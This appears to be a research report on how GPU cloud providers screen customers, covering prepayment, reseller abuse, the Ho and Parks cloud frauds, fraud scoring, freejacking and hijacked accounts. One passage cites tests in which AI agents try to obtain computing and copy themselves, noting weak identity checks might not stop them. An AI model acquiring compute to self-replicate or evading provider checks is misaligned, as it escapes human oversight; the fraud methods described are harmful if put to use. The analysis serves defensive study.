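Prepayment removes most of the credit a provider extends when it bills in arrears. The provider can lose only the amount by which usage exceeds the balance, and it can keep that close to zero by stopping the machines when the money runs out. RunPod bills every five minutes, so a customer spending $80 an hour could overrun by about $6.67 before the next check.

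RunPod also requires enough credit for an hour's use before it launches a machine. Hyperbolic's *Billing payments* lists the same requirement, along with a one-time deposit of $5.

Even when customers prepay by card, the owner of a stolen card can dispute the charge, so the provider has a financial reason to check whether the customer owns the card.

Cryptocurrency also removes one reason to check customers, because no bank will later take the money back on behalf of a defrauded cardholder. SaladCloud, which sells GPU computing, tells customers that it cannot reverse or refund their cryptocurrency payments. Once a payment settles, the provider can keep it whether the customer is a student, a criminal or a company under export restrictions, unless a court or regulator intervenes.

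RunPod tells customers who pay in cryptocurrency to complete "any required KYC verification" (KYC stands for "know your customer") before their first payment. Credit risk alone would not explain this, since it gives providers the least reason to question these customers. The requirement probably comes from the anti-money-laundering rules that payment companies have to follow, so financial regulation may lead providers to check identities even when they have no commercial reason to. The check establishes who is paying but not what they use the GPUs for.

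Trade law seems to have a similar effect at SF Compute, which takes payment in advance but still asks about sanctions and ownership. Both cases complicate the idea that private controls come before regulation, since some checks that look like ordinary company policy exist because a law already applies to the provider or its payment processor.

Prepayment is effective against theft from the provider. Cryptocurrency miners need someone else to pay, so a cloud that collects real money first faces little risk from them, even without identifying them. Prepayment also prevents an intruder in a customer's account from spending more than the remaining balance, unless automatic payment is on. It does not stop customers who pay to use GPUs for a crime or who are legally barred from using them.

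Prepayment is often better than a quota review for honest newcomers, but criminals can use it just as easily. The Google Cloud user who could not get one GPU for a Korean text-to-speech model could have started at RunPod with $10.

Providers that ask only for an email address and a prepaid balance also lack an identity check that might stop an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks using software tools. RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, measures the abilities an agent would need to copy itself without human help, including obtaining computing. Agents could often set up machines at a cloud provider, but they struggled to pass identity checks. That finding is probably out of date, because the institute later reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60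 percent in 2025. The tests used simplified environments, and they do not show how often an agent would get past a real provider's fraud team.

### RedVDS and the reseller problem

A reseller rents machines from one company and rents them out to its own customers. The owner deals with one account and one payer, however many people use the machines.

RedVDS, a reseller that served criminals, rented out virtual Windows servers starting in 2019. In January 2026, Microsoft announced that it had disrupted the business with help from law enforcement. The case shows how reselling can defeat customer checks, but because RedVDS rented ordinary servers rather than GPUs, it doesn't show how common the practice is in the GPU market.

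RedVDS sold access to servers but owned no data centres. Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026) traced the servers to at least five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. RedVDS customers paid in cryptocurrency, received login details, and used the servers mostly for phishing and payment fraud. According to its own terms, RedVDS set no usage caps and kept no activity logs. Microsoft attributed about $40 million in reported US fraud losses since March 2025 to activity on RedVDS servers.

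A hosting company could have capped the number of servers RedVDS rented, scored its payments for fraud risk and asked what the servers were for. These checks would have covered RedVDS but not the people using the servers. If RedVDS paid its bills on time, its payment record would have improved while its customers committed fraud. Renting from five companies could also have given RedVDS a separate set of limits at each.

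An identity check on RedVDS itself might have worked better, since RedVDS claimed to operate through a Bahamian company that did not exist. But RedVDS may have given the hosting companies a different name, and the check would not have revealed its customers unless RedVDS had to identify them too.

Microsoft recognised RedVDS servers by their computer name. The operator had copied a single Windows installation repeatedly, so every server Microsoft identified had the same name. The name appeared in the servers' remote-access certificates, where investigators could find it without seeing any payment records. Legitimate cloud providers randomise these names, and a more careful operator could have changed them.

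A criminal business could resell GPUs the same way, but it would have less to offer small customers. RedVDS kept its prices low partly by using unlicensed copies of Windows, whereas a GPU reseller would have to pay for expensive hardware or steal access to it. It would also compete with legitimate marketplaces that already accept cryptocurrency and ask for little more than an email address.

Providers look most closely at customers who want large clusters, so a reseller would be more useful to those customers. A solvent company with a clean record could sign the contract and let a restricted customer use the cluster. Data centres outside China that serve Chinese firms raise a similar question about who the real user is.

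CoreWeave's terms allow authorised resellers and treat the reseller as the customer. Its acceptable use policy makes customers responsible for violations by their end users. The policy gives CoreWeave grounds to suspend a reseller after discovering a violation, but no information about who the end users are. SF Compute customers need the company's permission to resell unused time, so SF Compute can at least know which customers are resellers.

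The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would extend identity checks to customers who buy US cloud services through foreign resellers. It would not have covered all the hosting companies that supplied RedVDS, since some were outside the United States.

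## Two frauds that won approval for more computing: Ho Jun Jia and Charles Parks

Ho Jun Jia, from Singapore, and Charles Parks, from Nebraska, each persuaded cloud providers to give them far more computing than a new account normally gets. Ho obtained about $5.4 million worth of computing from AWS and Google in the winter of 2017–18, and Parks obtained more than $3.5 million worth from two providers in 2021. Both used it to mine cryptocurrency and left most of the bills unpaid. Prosecutors charged both men, and the public record of their cases shows what they told the providers and what they got.

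### Ho and the Riot Games account

Ho first opened an AWS account under his own name in 2016 to mine cryptocurrency, and AWS barred him after a few months because he could not pay, according to The New Paper's *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services* (2022), a report from the Singapore court where he pleaded guilty.

In 2017, Ho forged US driving licences for members of a dark-web forum, and the forum's owner gave him the names, addresses and card details of 70 people in return. One of them was Marc Merrill, co-founder of Riot Games, which makes the video game League of Legends. Ho used Merrill's personal details to get through American Express's login recovery process, then redirected Merrill's account emails to his own address. On 3 November he opened an AWS account in Merrill's name. Anyone checking the payment details at that point would have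 found a genuine card belonging to a wealthy man.

Ho's supposed association with Merrill's employer also helped him get access to premium services, according to the US indictment, which describes the company as a "legitimate and sizable AWS customer" (quoted in O'Gara, 2019). Threatpost reported that Ho also registered a web domain imitating a business that the company had recently acquired. He then asked Amazon for additional privileges, according to The Register's *US charges Singapore coin miner with conning cloud firms*. US prosecutors alleged that he tricked providers into approving these privileges, along with more processing power, more storage and deferred billing (US Department of Justice, *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, 2019).

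AWS suspended the account for verification more than once, and each time Ho got the documents he needed from Merrill's American Express account. He also forged a driving licence using a photograph of Merrill he had found online. The documents helped to show that Merrill existed and held the card, but not that Merrill had sent them. AWS already did business with Merrill's company, so a call to a known contact there might have exposed the fraud, but the court reports do not mention such a call.

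Ho's AWS usage rose from about $120,000 in November to $1.87 million in December and $3.21 million in January. The December and January figures are from The New Paper, and the November figure is what remains of the total of about $5.2 million. In January he was using nearly $5,000 of computing an hour, enough for about 165 machines at an illustrative $30 an hour each. US prosecutors said he was briefly one of AWS's largest consumers of data by volume.

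AWS tried to charge Merrill's card for the December services and failed, but Ho persuaded the company to keep the machines running. AWS suspended the account on 27 January 2018, after sending several emails asking for payment and receiving none. If it had suspended the account when the charge failed, it would have avoided much of January's usage, which accounted for about 60 percent of its total loss.

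Ho had opened a Google Cloud account in Merrill's name on the same day as the AWS one and used it to obtain about $250,000 of computing. Google told him that it could not collect payment, then suspended the account on 23 February, according to HostAdvice's *Singaporean Deceived AWS and Google For Cloud Computing Services*. The stolen identity had kept working at Google for almost four weeks after the AWS suspension.

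Merrill's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud. AWS and Google later refunded American Express, so the providers bore the loss.

### Differences between the American and Singaporean accounts

The US Department of Justice put the unpaid services at more than $5 million. The Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* puts the services Ho obtained at $5.4 million. The figures may differ because they cover different usage. AWS usage in December and January comes to $5.08 million, while the Singaporean figure also includes Google and the first month at AWS.

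The dates differ too. US prosecutors dated the scheme from October 2017 to February 2018, a period that includes the theft of Merrill's details and ends with Google's suspension. Singaporean police dated the mining from November 2017 to March 2018. They also dated Ho's arrest to 24 September 2019, two days before the date the US release gives for his entry into custody.

The police say Ho posed as Merrill "on at least 40 occasions". Other reports use the same number for the times he bought or received AWS services, so it does not establish that he had 40 conversations with a reviewer. The number and seniority of the AWS employees who dealt with him are not public.

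A Singapore judge sentenced Ho to 10 years in prison in June 2022. The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022) reports that his 12 charges included unauthorised access to computer material and drug consumption as well as cheating, so the sentence was not for the cloud fraud alone.

Ho also opened an AWS account in the name of another victim, Harold Borland, and obtained $21 of services with it. The reports don't say whether Ho ever asked for more on that account, so the small sum may not mean that AWS was less trusting of a less famous name.

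### Parks and the 10,000 students

Parks relied mostly on his own companies, such as MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. Between January and August 2021 he registered accounts with two providers under various names, company affiliations and email addresses. Prosecutors did not name the providers, but they described one as an e-commerce and cloud company based in Seattle and the other as a software company based in Redmond, according to DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*. These are almost certainly Amazon and Microsoft.

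Parks told one provider that he was building "a global online training company" and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously", according to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). He had no training business and no students. But his companies existed, at least on paper, so a reviewer who looked one up in a business register might have been reassured.

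The story also gave a commercial reason for needing a lot of computing quickly. It was a weaker reason for needing GPUs, because a course website runs mainly on ordinary servers. Parks still asked the Seattle provider repeatedly for expensive GPU machines and launched tens of thousands of them, according to the indictment as quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Alleged cryptojacking scheme consumed $3.5M of stolen computing to make just $1M* (2024). The machines did not all run at once or for long. The provider lost a little over $2.5 million, or about $125 per launch if there were only 20,000 launches.

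Both providers approved higher service levels and deferred billing for Parks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). When they asked him about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances, he deflected. Prosecutors did not explain exactly how he persuaded the providers' staff, so it is unclear whether his mention of 10,000 students convinced anyone or whether the reviewer barely looked at his answer.

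Suspension worked on individual accounts, but both men came back. Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that Parks had five accounts at the Seattle provider, and twice he was using a new one within a day of losing the last for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". The provider had correctly identified him as a bad customer but did not recognise him when he returned. Ho similarly returned to AWS as Merrill a year after AWS had barred him.

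The Justice Department didn't explain in its announcements why the scheme ended in August 2021. The FBI arrested Parks in April 2024. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and the court left the amount of restitution for later.

### Why mining pays only if the bill goes unpaid

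Parks mined a little over $970,000 of cryptocurrency with $3.5 million of computing, or about 28 cents for each dollar of computing. He would have lost money if he had paid his bills, but he didn't pay, so almost all of the $970,000 was profit. He boasted on YouTube that he had spent ten days writing a mining script and then hadn't worked for the rest of the year.

The return is low because miners compete for a roughly fixed number of coins, which they share in proportion to the computing they contribute. When mining is profitable, more people join and everyone's share shrinks, until only those with low costs make money. These miners tend to own their hardware and buy cheap electricity. Someone renting from a hyperscaler also pays for its buildings, staff and profit, and for the convenience of stopping at any time, none of which produces more coins.

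Two other cases fit the pattern. Ho's 1,468 units of Ether were worth between S$818,000 and S$2.14 million (roughly US$0.6 million to US$1.6 million), according to the court report. Armbrust, a Minnesota man, mined Ether using a former employer's AWS account, and the US Department of Justice gave figures for the company's costs and his proceeds.

| Miner | Computing taken | Cryptocurrency obtained | Return per dollar of computing |
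|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | About $5.45 million | About $0.6 million to $1.6 million | 11 to 29 cents |
| Parks | More than $3.5 million | More than $970,000 | About 28 cents |
| Armbrust | More than $45,000 | More than $7,000 | About 16 cents |

Ho's range is the least certain because the Singaporean prosecutor said only that the AWS services had produced part of the Ether, and the American indictment also mentions other coins. The computing is presumably valued at customer prices, so the providers' own costs would have been lower, particularly if the machines would otherwise have stood idle.

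These numbers show why miners push so hard for higher limits. A paying customer stops adding machines when the next one costs more than it earns, but someone who never intends to pay gains from every extra machine. Only the quota, the supply of hardware or a suspension limits how many machines they can run.

The two frauds also expose a weakness in using payment history as a test of trust. At Parks's rate of return, a fraudster can pay more than a quarter of the total bill and still profit. Someone could pay the first $500,000 on time, use that record to get higher limits, default on the next $3 million and still make about $470,000. Ho's first month at AWS accounted for about 2 percent of his total there, so paying for it would have been a cheap way to look reliable.

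### Deferred billing

Deferred billing made both frauds worse. A higher quota lets a customer run more machines, and deferred billing lets those machines run longer before the provider stops them, so the possible loss grows with the product of the two. At $30 an hour for each machine, a provider that raises a quota from 8 machines to 40 and waits 60 days for payment instead of 30 can lose $1,728,000, ten times as much as before.

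Waiting for payment also delays the best evidence of fraud, which is a failed charge. Ho and Parks could invent an identity, a business or an excuse, but neither could make a failed charge succeed. A provider that agrees to wait gives up that evidence because it trusts the customer's explanation, even though a failed charge should have made it doubt that explanation.

A provider can have ordinary reasons to agree, though. Large companies usually pay by invoice weeks after using a service, and a bank might well decline a $1.87 million card charge that the cardholder meant to make. AWS also had to consider what it might lose by cutting off a co-founder of an important customer over a card problem. It may well have been right that Marc Merrill would pay, but it was wrong to believe that he was the one asking.

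AWS could have kept Ho's existing machines running while refusing to let him start more, or asked for a bank transfer before January's usage built up. Either step would have limited the loss without shutting down a genuine customer. Prepayment, which many smaller clouds require of everyone, would have prevented most of the loss, although Ho might still have charged some of the prepayments to Merrill's card.

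### If they had paid

Ho lost access at both AWS and Google because bills went unpaid. A customer with the same usage who paid on time would not have been cut off for that reason. AWS's identity checks would still have interrupted the account, but a customer using their own name could have answered them with genuine documents. The payments by Merrill's staff provide partial evidence for this. While the account seemed to be in good standing, AWS let its monthly usage grow about fifteenfold, from roughly $120,000 to $1.87 million.

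Parks's case is less clear. His providers asked about his data usage as well as his balances, so a paying customer might have faced the same questions about usage. But a reviewer has less reason to press a customer who pays, and may have commercial reasons not to.

A cryptocurrency miner is unlikely to pay for cloud computing, because mining there loses money. People whose computing is worth more to them than it costs might pay, such as a criminal group cracking valuable passwords or a company that the law bars from using advanced chips. The reviews in these two cases mostly tested whether a customer was commercially plausible, and such a customer could pass that test without lying about its name or finances.

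A fraud as large as Ho's could pay for a substantial AI training run today, provided the GPUs were available. At an illustrative $3 an hour for an H100 running at about 40 percent of its peak, $5.2 million would buy about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the European Union's threshold. The GPUs Ho could rent in 2017 were much weaker.

### What has changed since

There is little public evidence that providers changed their reviews because of either case. In 2021, three years after Ho, Parks obtained higher limits and deferred billing with a false story, as Ho had. If AWS was the Seattle provider, this suggests that whatever it learned from Ho's fraud was not enough to stop Parks.

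The losses are weak evidence that controls improved. Ho took $5.2 million in computing through essentially one AWS account in under three months, while Parks needed five accounts and up to eight months to take about half as much from the Seattle provider. Earlier suspensions might explain the difference, but so might Parks's lack of a famous name or a link to a large existing customer to help him win approval.

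AWS does not appear to have cut its starting GPU quota as a quick response to Ho, since the documented default was still 128 vCPUs more than a year after his suspension. A starting quota of zero would have forced Ho and Parks to request GPUs, but both did so anyway and received them.

Toulas (2024), reporting on Parks's arrest, recommended stricter identity checks, lower caps for new accounts and better detection of unusual activity. The identity checks would probably have helped most with Parks, if they had linked his five accounts to him. To catch Ho, the checks would have had to cover more than documents, for example by comparing his face with the licence on a live video call.

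## Mass free-trial sign-ups and payment fraud scoring

Ho and Parks each persuaded providers to raise the limits on a few accounts. Other fraudsters use software to open thousands of accounts, each too small to attract a reviewer's attention, and consume the free trial resources. A provider can't question that many applicants, so it relies on payment fraud scoring to decide whom to accept, refuse or check further.

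### How a sign-up becomes a score

Cloud providers don't publish their scoring formulas, but the general method is the same across online commerce. Software collects signals while the applicant signs up, and a statistical model turns them into an estimated chance of fraud.

Some of the signals come from the payment card. A provider can ask the card's bank to authorise a small sum, which shows that the card works but not that the applicant owns it. GitLab (2021), which hosts software projects, requests authorisation for one dollar and never collects it. Virtual cards, which are card numbers generated by an app, weaken this signal. They often look like ordinary cards, and a single-use number may pass the first check but fail when the provider later tries to charge it.

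Other signals come from the device, the network and the applicant's behaviour. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) recommends checking whether a connection runs through a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from someone's home. It also recommends looking for patterns in names, postal addresses and email addresses, and measuring mouse movements, click timing and typing rhythm to tell people from bots. Velocity, the number of sign-ups or payments that share some detail within a short time, is also useful.

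Links to known accounts matter most against mass sign-ups, because each account may look harmless by itself. Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* connected GitHub users with different names because they sent their coins to the same wallet. A cloud provider can look for a shared card or device in the same way.

The model uses past accounts that turned out to be honest or fraudulent to set the weight of each signal. A simple version multiplies the odds of fraud by a factor for each signal. Suppose one sign-up in ten is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 9. If fraudsters are six times as likely as honest customers to use a proxy, an applicant with a proxy has odds of 6 to 9, or a 40 percent chance of fraud. If honest customers are three times as likely as fraudsters to give a billing address that matches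 the card, a match lowers that applicant's odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. This calculation assumes the two signals are independent, which real signals rarely are.

Applicants with low scores usually get in, and those with very high scores don't. For scores in the middle, a provider has several options:

- **A deposit or prepayment** reduces what the provider can lose. Microsoft recommends small validation charges or prepayment for high-risk customers, and a backup payment method for larger transactions.
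- **A phone or identity check** gives the provider more evidence, but excludes some honest people who lack the right documents. Microsoft warns that deepfake video can now defeat checks that ask an applicant to blink or turn their head, so a live video check is weaker evidence than it was when Ho impersonated Merrill.
- **A lower limit** caps the loss and lets the provider wait for more evidence.
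- **Manual review** allows someone to consider unusual circumstances, but it is too slow and expensive for thousands of sign-ups an hour.

Scoring can continue after an account opens. Microsoft advises companies to deactivate accounts that later analysis identifies as fraudulent. This helps when a pattern becomes visible only across many accounts.

### Blocked fraud and lost customers

Suppose a GPU cloud receives 10,000 sign-ups in a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Each fraudster it accepts costs $300 in unpaid computing, and each honest customer it loses costs $100 in profit. The cloud's fraud scores sort the applicants into three groups.

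| Estimated chance of fraud | Honest applicants | Fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 percent | 8,300 | 100 |
| 20 to 70 percent | 600 | 300 |
| Above 70 percent | 100 | 600 |

If the provider refuses only the riskiest group, it accepts 400 fraudsters and loses 100 honest customers, for a total cost of $130,000. If it also refuses the middle group, its fraud losses fall from $120,000 to $30,000, but it loses 700 honest customers, so the total cost falls only to $100,000.

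Requiring a deposit from the middle group could do better than either. If it deters 240 of the 300 fraudsters and 60 of the 600 honest applicants, the provider accepts 160 fraudsters and loses 160 honest customers in all, and the total cost falls to $64,000.

Let *p* be the chance of fraud, *L* the loss from accepting a fraudster and *V* the profit from an honest customer. If the provider can only accept or refuse a sign-up, refusing costs less on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *V*, or equivalently when *p* is above *V* / (*V* + *L*). This cut-off falls as the possible loss rises, and in the example it is 25 percent.

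The cut-off would be about 91 percent for a small trial on ordinary processors with a possible loss of $10, and about 3 percent for a GPU machine on which a fraudster could run up $3,000. An applicant with a 10 percent chance of being a fraudster would therefore get the trial but not the GPU machine. A provider can thus be stricter with GPUs than with ordinary processors while using the same fraud estimate for each applicant.

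Fraud scoring burdens some honest customers more than others. Someone who travels, uses privacy software or pays with a virtual card looks more like a fraudster on paper than an established company does.

The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone but the provider, so *L* is zero for a password cracker who pays.

### PurpleUrchin

The PurpleUrchin campaign mined cryptocurrency on free and trial accounts, a practice that security researchers call freejacking. Many of the accounts were at services that automatically build and test software. Morin (2022) described the campaign for the security company Sysdig in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*. Sysdig had found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at the application host Heroku and 900 at the software-building service Buddy.

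Three months later, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much higher count. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reported more than 130,000 accounts across several services, including 100,723 at Heroku. Unit 42 analysed more than 250 gigabytes of data from the operation, which it traced back to August 2019. Some of the accounts may have been created after Sysdig's report, but Sysdig had probably seen only a small part of the campaign.

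Sysdig published its findings in October 2022, but in November the group was still opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute, each with 2,000 free minutes of computing a month. At that rate, if GitHub had closed none of the accounts and each had used its full allowance, an average of 6,000 to 10,000 machines would have been running at any moment. The limit on each account did little to restrict the group's total computing, because opening another account cost almost nothing.

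The PurpleUrchin campaign relied mainly on CPUs. Its GitHub miner used an algorithm designed for CPUs, and Trend Micro describes GitHub's standard machines as having two vCPUs and no GPU. Microsoft considers GPUs far more effective for mining, so the group probably used CPUs because that was what the free plans offered. The campaign is good evidence that mass sign-ups can defeat limits on free computing, but it does not show that they would also work for obtaining large numbers of GPUs.

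Morin estimated that each free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month and that accounts elsewhere cost $7 to $10. To earn $137, the group would have needed several thousand accounts and about $103,000 of GitHub's computing, a return of about 0.13 cents per dollar. Parks made about 28 cents per dollar. The cost estimates are based on prices for paying customers, so GitHub's actual expense was probably lower.

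At $15 a month per account, $103,000 covers roughly 6,900 accounts for one month, and each account earned the group about two cents. Even a tiny cost per account would have made this mining unprofitable, which helps explain why providers turned to card checks.

At Morin's rates, 100,723 Heroku accounts running for one month each would have used about $0.7 million to $1 million of computing. Heroku has not confirmed such a figure, and some accounts may have run for much less or much more than a month.

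Unit 42 also found unpaid balances on some accounts, which suggested that the group had used fake or stolen cards. One of the largest was $190, though Unit 42 suspected there were larger ones it had not seen. A fraudster would need about 27,000 accounts with $190 unpaid on each to match what Ho took from AWS through essentially one account. Low limits reduce the loss per account, so a fraudster without a persuasive story needs many more accounts to take the same amount.

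### Card requirements and the end of free plans

GitLab had faced similar abuse before anyone publicly identified PurpleUrchin. In May 2021, it began requiring new free users to provide a valid card before using their 400 free minutes of computing on its shared machines. Existing users, users who supplied their own machines, and those in GitLab's education and open-source programmes were exempt. Trial users without a card could contact the sales team. GitLab expected the change to make abuse more expensive but not to end it.

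GitLab's staff proposal *Add "Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse"* says that the card requirement helped at first, but that abuse on the free plan was rising again within months. It proposed storing non-identifying card data so that investigators could spot accounts that shared a card. A fraudster who might otherwise use one working card for many accounts would then need a steady supply of new cards.

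Heroku went further and ended its free plans on 28 November 2022. When it announced the change that August, it cited the "extraordinary amount of effort" its staff were spending on fraud and abuse (Heroku, 2022). PurpleUrchin's accounts may well have been part of the problem, since Unit 42 found that the group had been using Heroku since at least November 2021. Sysdig's report naming the group came out two months after the announcement, so it did not prompt the change.

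Ending a free plan stops honest users as well as fraudsters. More than 20,000 people with diabetes, or parents of children with diabetes, used Heroku to host Nightscout, an application for monitoring blood glucose remotely. Heroku said most of these installations ran on free plans. When it announced the end of those plans, its cheapest paid plan for running an application was $7 a month, a new bill for families, though a small one by a company's standards.

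### Trial abuse at AI services

AI services have a similar problem with free trials. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes miners who used free online courses from Coursera to access Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models. Google's ordinary free trial excludes GPUs, but a provider also has to check who can use its other free offers, including those made through partners.

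In more recent cases, abusers take access to AI models instead of renting machines. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) reported losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year at ChatPRD, an AI service for product managers. Fraudsters had farmed free trials and resold promotional codes, among other schemes. Vo eventually ended free trials, as Heroku had ended its free plans.

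Reselling stolen access to AI models is more profitable than mining cryptocurrency on free processors. *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (Papp, 2026) described fraudsters selling access to leading models at a tenth of the normal price. At that price, a dollar's worth of stolen model use brings in about 10 cents, roughly 75 times the return Morin estimated for PurpleUrchin. A check that costs a fraudster a few cents per account would have made PurpleUrchin unprofitable, but it would barely affect a reseller whose trial accounts each include several dollars of model use.

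These cases involve GPUs only indirectly, because the AI company or its cloud provider runs the machines. The fraudster gets answers from a model and usually cannot use the hardware to train one.

### What the published numbers count

Microsoft publishes the largest figures on blocked fraud. Its *Cyber Signals Issue 9* reports that between April 2024 and April 2025 the company stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts, rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to its partner programmes and blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-ups an hour. The $4 billion covers fraud and scams against Microsoft and its customers, including consumers, so it is not an estimate of stolen cloud computing.

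The sign-up figure covers all of Microsoft's services. Some of the bots may have been used to get free cloud trials, but others may have been used to create email accounts for spam. Microsoft does not separate the two or count how many bots were later used to request a GPU.

The number Microsoft reported blocking is also hard to reconcile with its 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, which says that bad bots made more than 90 percent of the 15.9 billion requests to create Microsoft accounts in the first half of that year. That comes to at least 14.3 billion requests, or about 3.3 million an hour, twice the number reported blocked. The periods and counting methods may differ, or many bots may have got through. Microsoft does not say how many succeeded.

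The companies that publish figures on abuse often have something to gain from them.

| Figure | Who might benefit from it | Does it measure GPU rental fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion in fraud attempts stopped (Microsoft) | Microsoft, which sells security products and wants customers to trust its services | No, it covers all kinds of fraud |
| 1.6 million bot sign-ups blocked an hour (Microsoft) | Microsoft, for the same reasons | No, it covers all its services |
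| More than 130,000 PurpleUrchin accounts (Unit 42) | Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security | No, mainly ordinary processors |
| $103,000 of computing to earn $137 (Morin) | Sysdig, which sells cloud security | No, ordinary processors |
| Tens of thousands of dollars lost (Vo) | Vo, through publicity, though admitting losses is also embarrassing | No, use of an AI service |

Payment companies have a similar interest. Singh (2026), in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, warned that free sign-ups can damage AI companies' profit margins. Singh is an executive at Stripe, which sells fraud screening. The warning may still be right, and it agrees with Vo's experience, but neither source gives an industry-wide rate of abuse.

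### Why blocked attempts are hard to count

Microsoft obtained a US court order in 2023 to seize websites belonging to Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft calculated that the group had created about 750 million of them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft just disrupted a cyber crime group behind 750 million fraudulent accounts*. The public learned of this failure, like the frauds by Ho and Parks, through a court case, but blocked sign-ups rarely leave such a record.

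At 1.6 million an hour, Microsoft blocks 750 million sign-up attempts in about 20 days. Comparing blocked attempts with accounts created doesn't give a valid success rate, because a single script can add a thousand blocked attempts and create only one account, or none. Better blocking can even raise the number of blocked attempts if it makes scripts try more often.

Providers also can't be sure that everyone they block is a fraudster, because an applicant they turn away never has the chance to pay or default. A model trained only on accepted accounts can keep rejecting a type of honest customer for years. A provider could test for this by accepting a small random sample of suspicious applicants under very low limits and seeing how many pay, but it would have to tolerate some fraud.

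A provider has reason to keep its methods secret, as Google does with its quota criteria, but it could still publish totals, such as how many distinct applicants it refused GPUs because of suspected fraud, how much computing they wanted, and how many successfully appealed. Microsoft (2026) names the theft of AI serving capacity as a threat on the page introducing its latest *Digital Defense Report*, but the key figures on that page cover subjects such as data theft and phishing and don't include a count of blocked sign-ups.

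## Intruders who use a victim's approved quota

Payment fraud scoring can catch people who open accounts with no intention of paying, but it doesn't help when an intruder logs in to an account that a legitimate customer opened years ago. The provider checked that customer's card and identity at sign-up and doesn't repeat those checks when somebody else uses the customer's credentials.

The checks that continue after sign-up are not much better at detecting the change, because the charges go to a real company with a working card. Ho and Parks lost accounts after their bills went unpaid. In a hijacked account the charge may go through, and the first person to notice may be whoever reads the victim's invoice. Providers also raise limits for customers who spend and pay, so the accounts they trust most are the most valuable to steal.

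Stolen logins are a common way into cloud accounts. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers incidents that its Mandiant security consultants handled in the second half of 2025. In 83 percent of them, intruders got in through identity weaknesses, such as phished or stolen credentials. They targeted data in 73 percent of cloud-related incidents. Another 5 percent involved hijacked cloud infrastructure, but the report's examples are phishing campaigns rather than mining or AI. Theft of computing may be more common than these figures suggest, because a company is more likely to call in consultants over stolen data than over an inflated bill.

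### How quota caps a theft

An intruder in a hijacked account can start new machines only within the part of the quota that the victim isn't using. If the quota for one family of machines in one region is *q* vCPUs, the victim is using *u* of them and each vCPU costs *c* per hour, the intruder can add at most (*q* − *u*) × *c* to the hourly bill. The maximum for the whole account is the sum of this amount over every family and region, including regions where the victim has never run anything.

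*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) gives the price of AWS's 96-vCPU machine with eight A100 GPUs as $32.77 an hour. The table shows the most an intruder could spend on these machines if the victim were using none of its P quota and the price were the same everywhere.

| P quota in each region | Regions with that quota | A100 machines | Maximum cost per day |
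|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | 0 | $0 |
| 96 vCPUs | 1 | 1 | $786 |
| 192 vCPUs | 1 | 2 | $1,573 |
| 192 vCPUs | 10 | 20 | $15,730 |
| 1,920 vCPUs | 10 | 200 | $157,296 |

A quota limits how fast an intruder can steal computing time, but not the total they can steal. With 20 machines running, the bill would pass $100,000 in just under a week and keep growing until someone noticed.

Quota also has no effect on an intruder who takes over machines the victim is already running, because mining on them requires no extra quota. It may not change the victim's bill either. In late 2025, Google Cloud saw intruders exploit a flaw in a popular web framework and install mining software within about 48 hours of the flaw becoming public.

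### Microsoft's incident responders

Microsoft's 2023 analysis found fees above $300,000 in some hijacked accounts. It also found that intruders without permission to raise a victim's quota used what was already approved, often exhausting it in several regions. In those cases, the quota limited the damage until someone noticed the machines.

Other intruders got the quota raised first, in some cases up to a month before they started any machines. Microsoft doesn't explain the wait. It helps the intruder in one way, because a reviewer would see only a request from a customer in good standing, with no suspicious machines running, but it also gives the victim up to a month to notice the change.

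The intruders who waited a month evidently passed the review that Microsoft believes makes such requests risky. A review based on payment history would find nothing wrong, because the history is the victim's. Microsoft has not published how many intruders' requests its staff refused, so the review may have stopped many or very few.

Running up a $300,000 bill takes either a large quota or a long time. At AWS's price, that amount would pay for 38 of the A100 machines for ten days, or four of them for about three months. The type of GPU also matters. In Microsoft's comparison, an A100 mined about seven times as fast as a T4, so an intruder had less to gain from a victim with quota only for older chips.

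Once intruders began to deploy machines, they worked fast. One of them went through region after region and finished within three hours. Microsoft found several signs that could have given such an intruder away:

- The user had never created a machine before.
- Nobody in the organisation had used GPUs before.
- The machines were in regions the organisation didn't normally use.
- The same user caused a string of failed launches because the quota for several types of machine had run out.

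The last sign means that low quotas can also help detect intruders. A script that keeps requesting machines beyond the account's quota causes repeated errors, and the victim or the provider can set an alarm for them.

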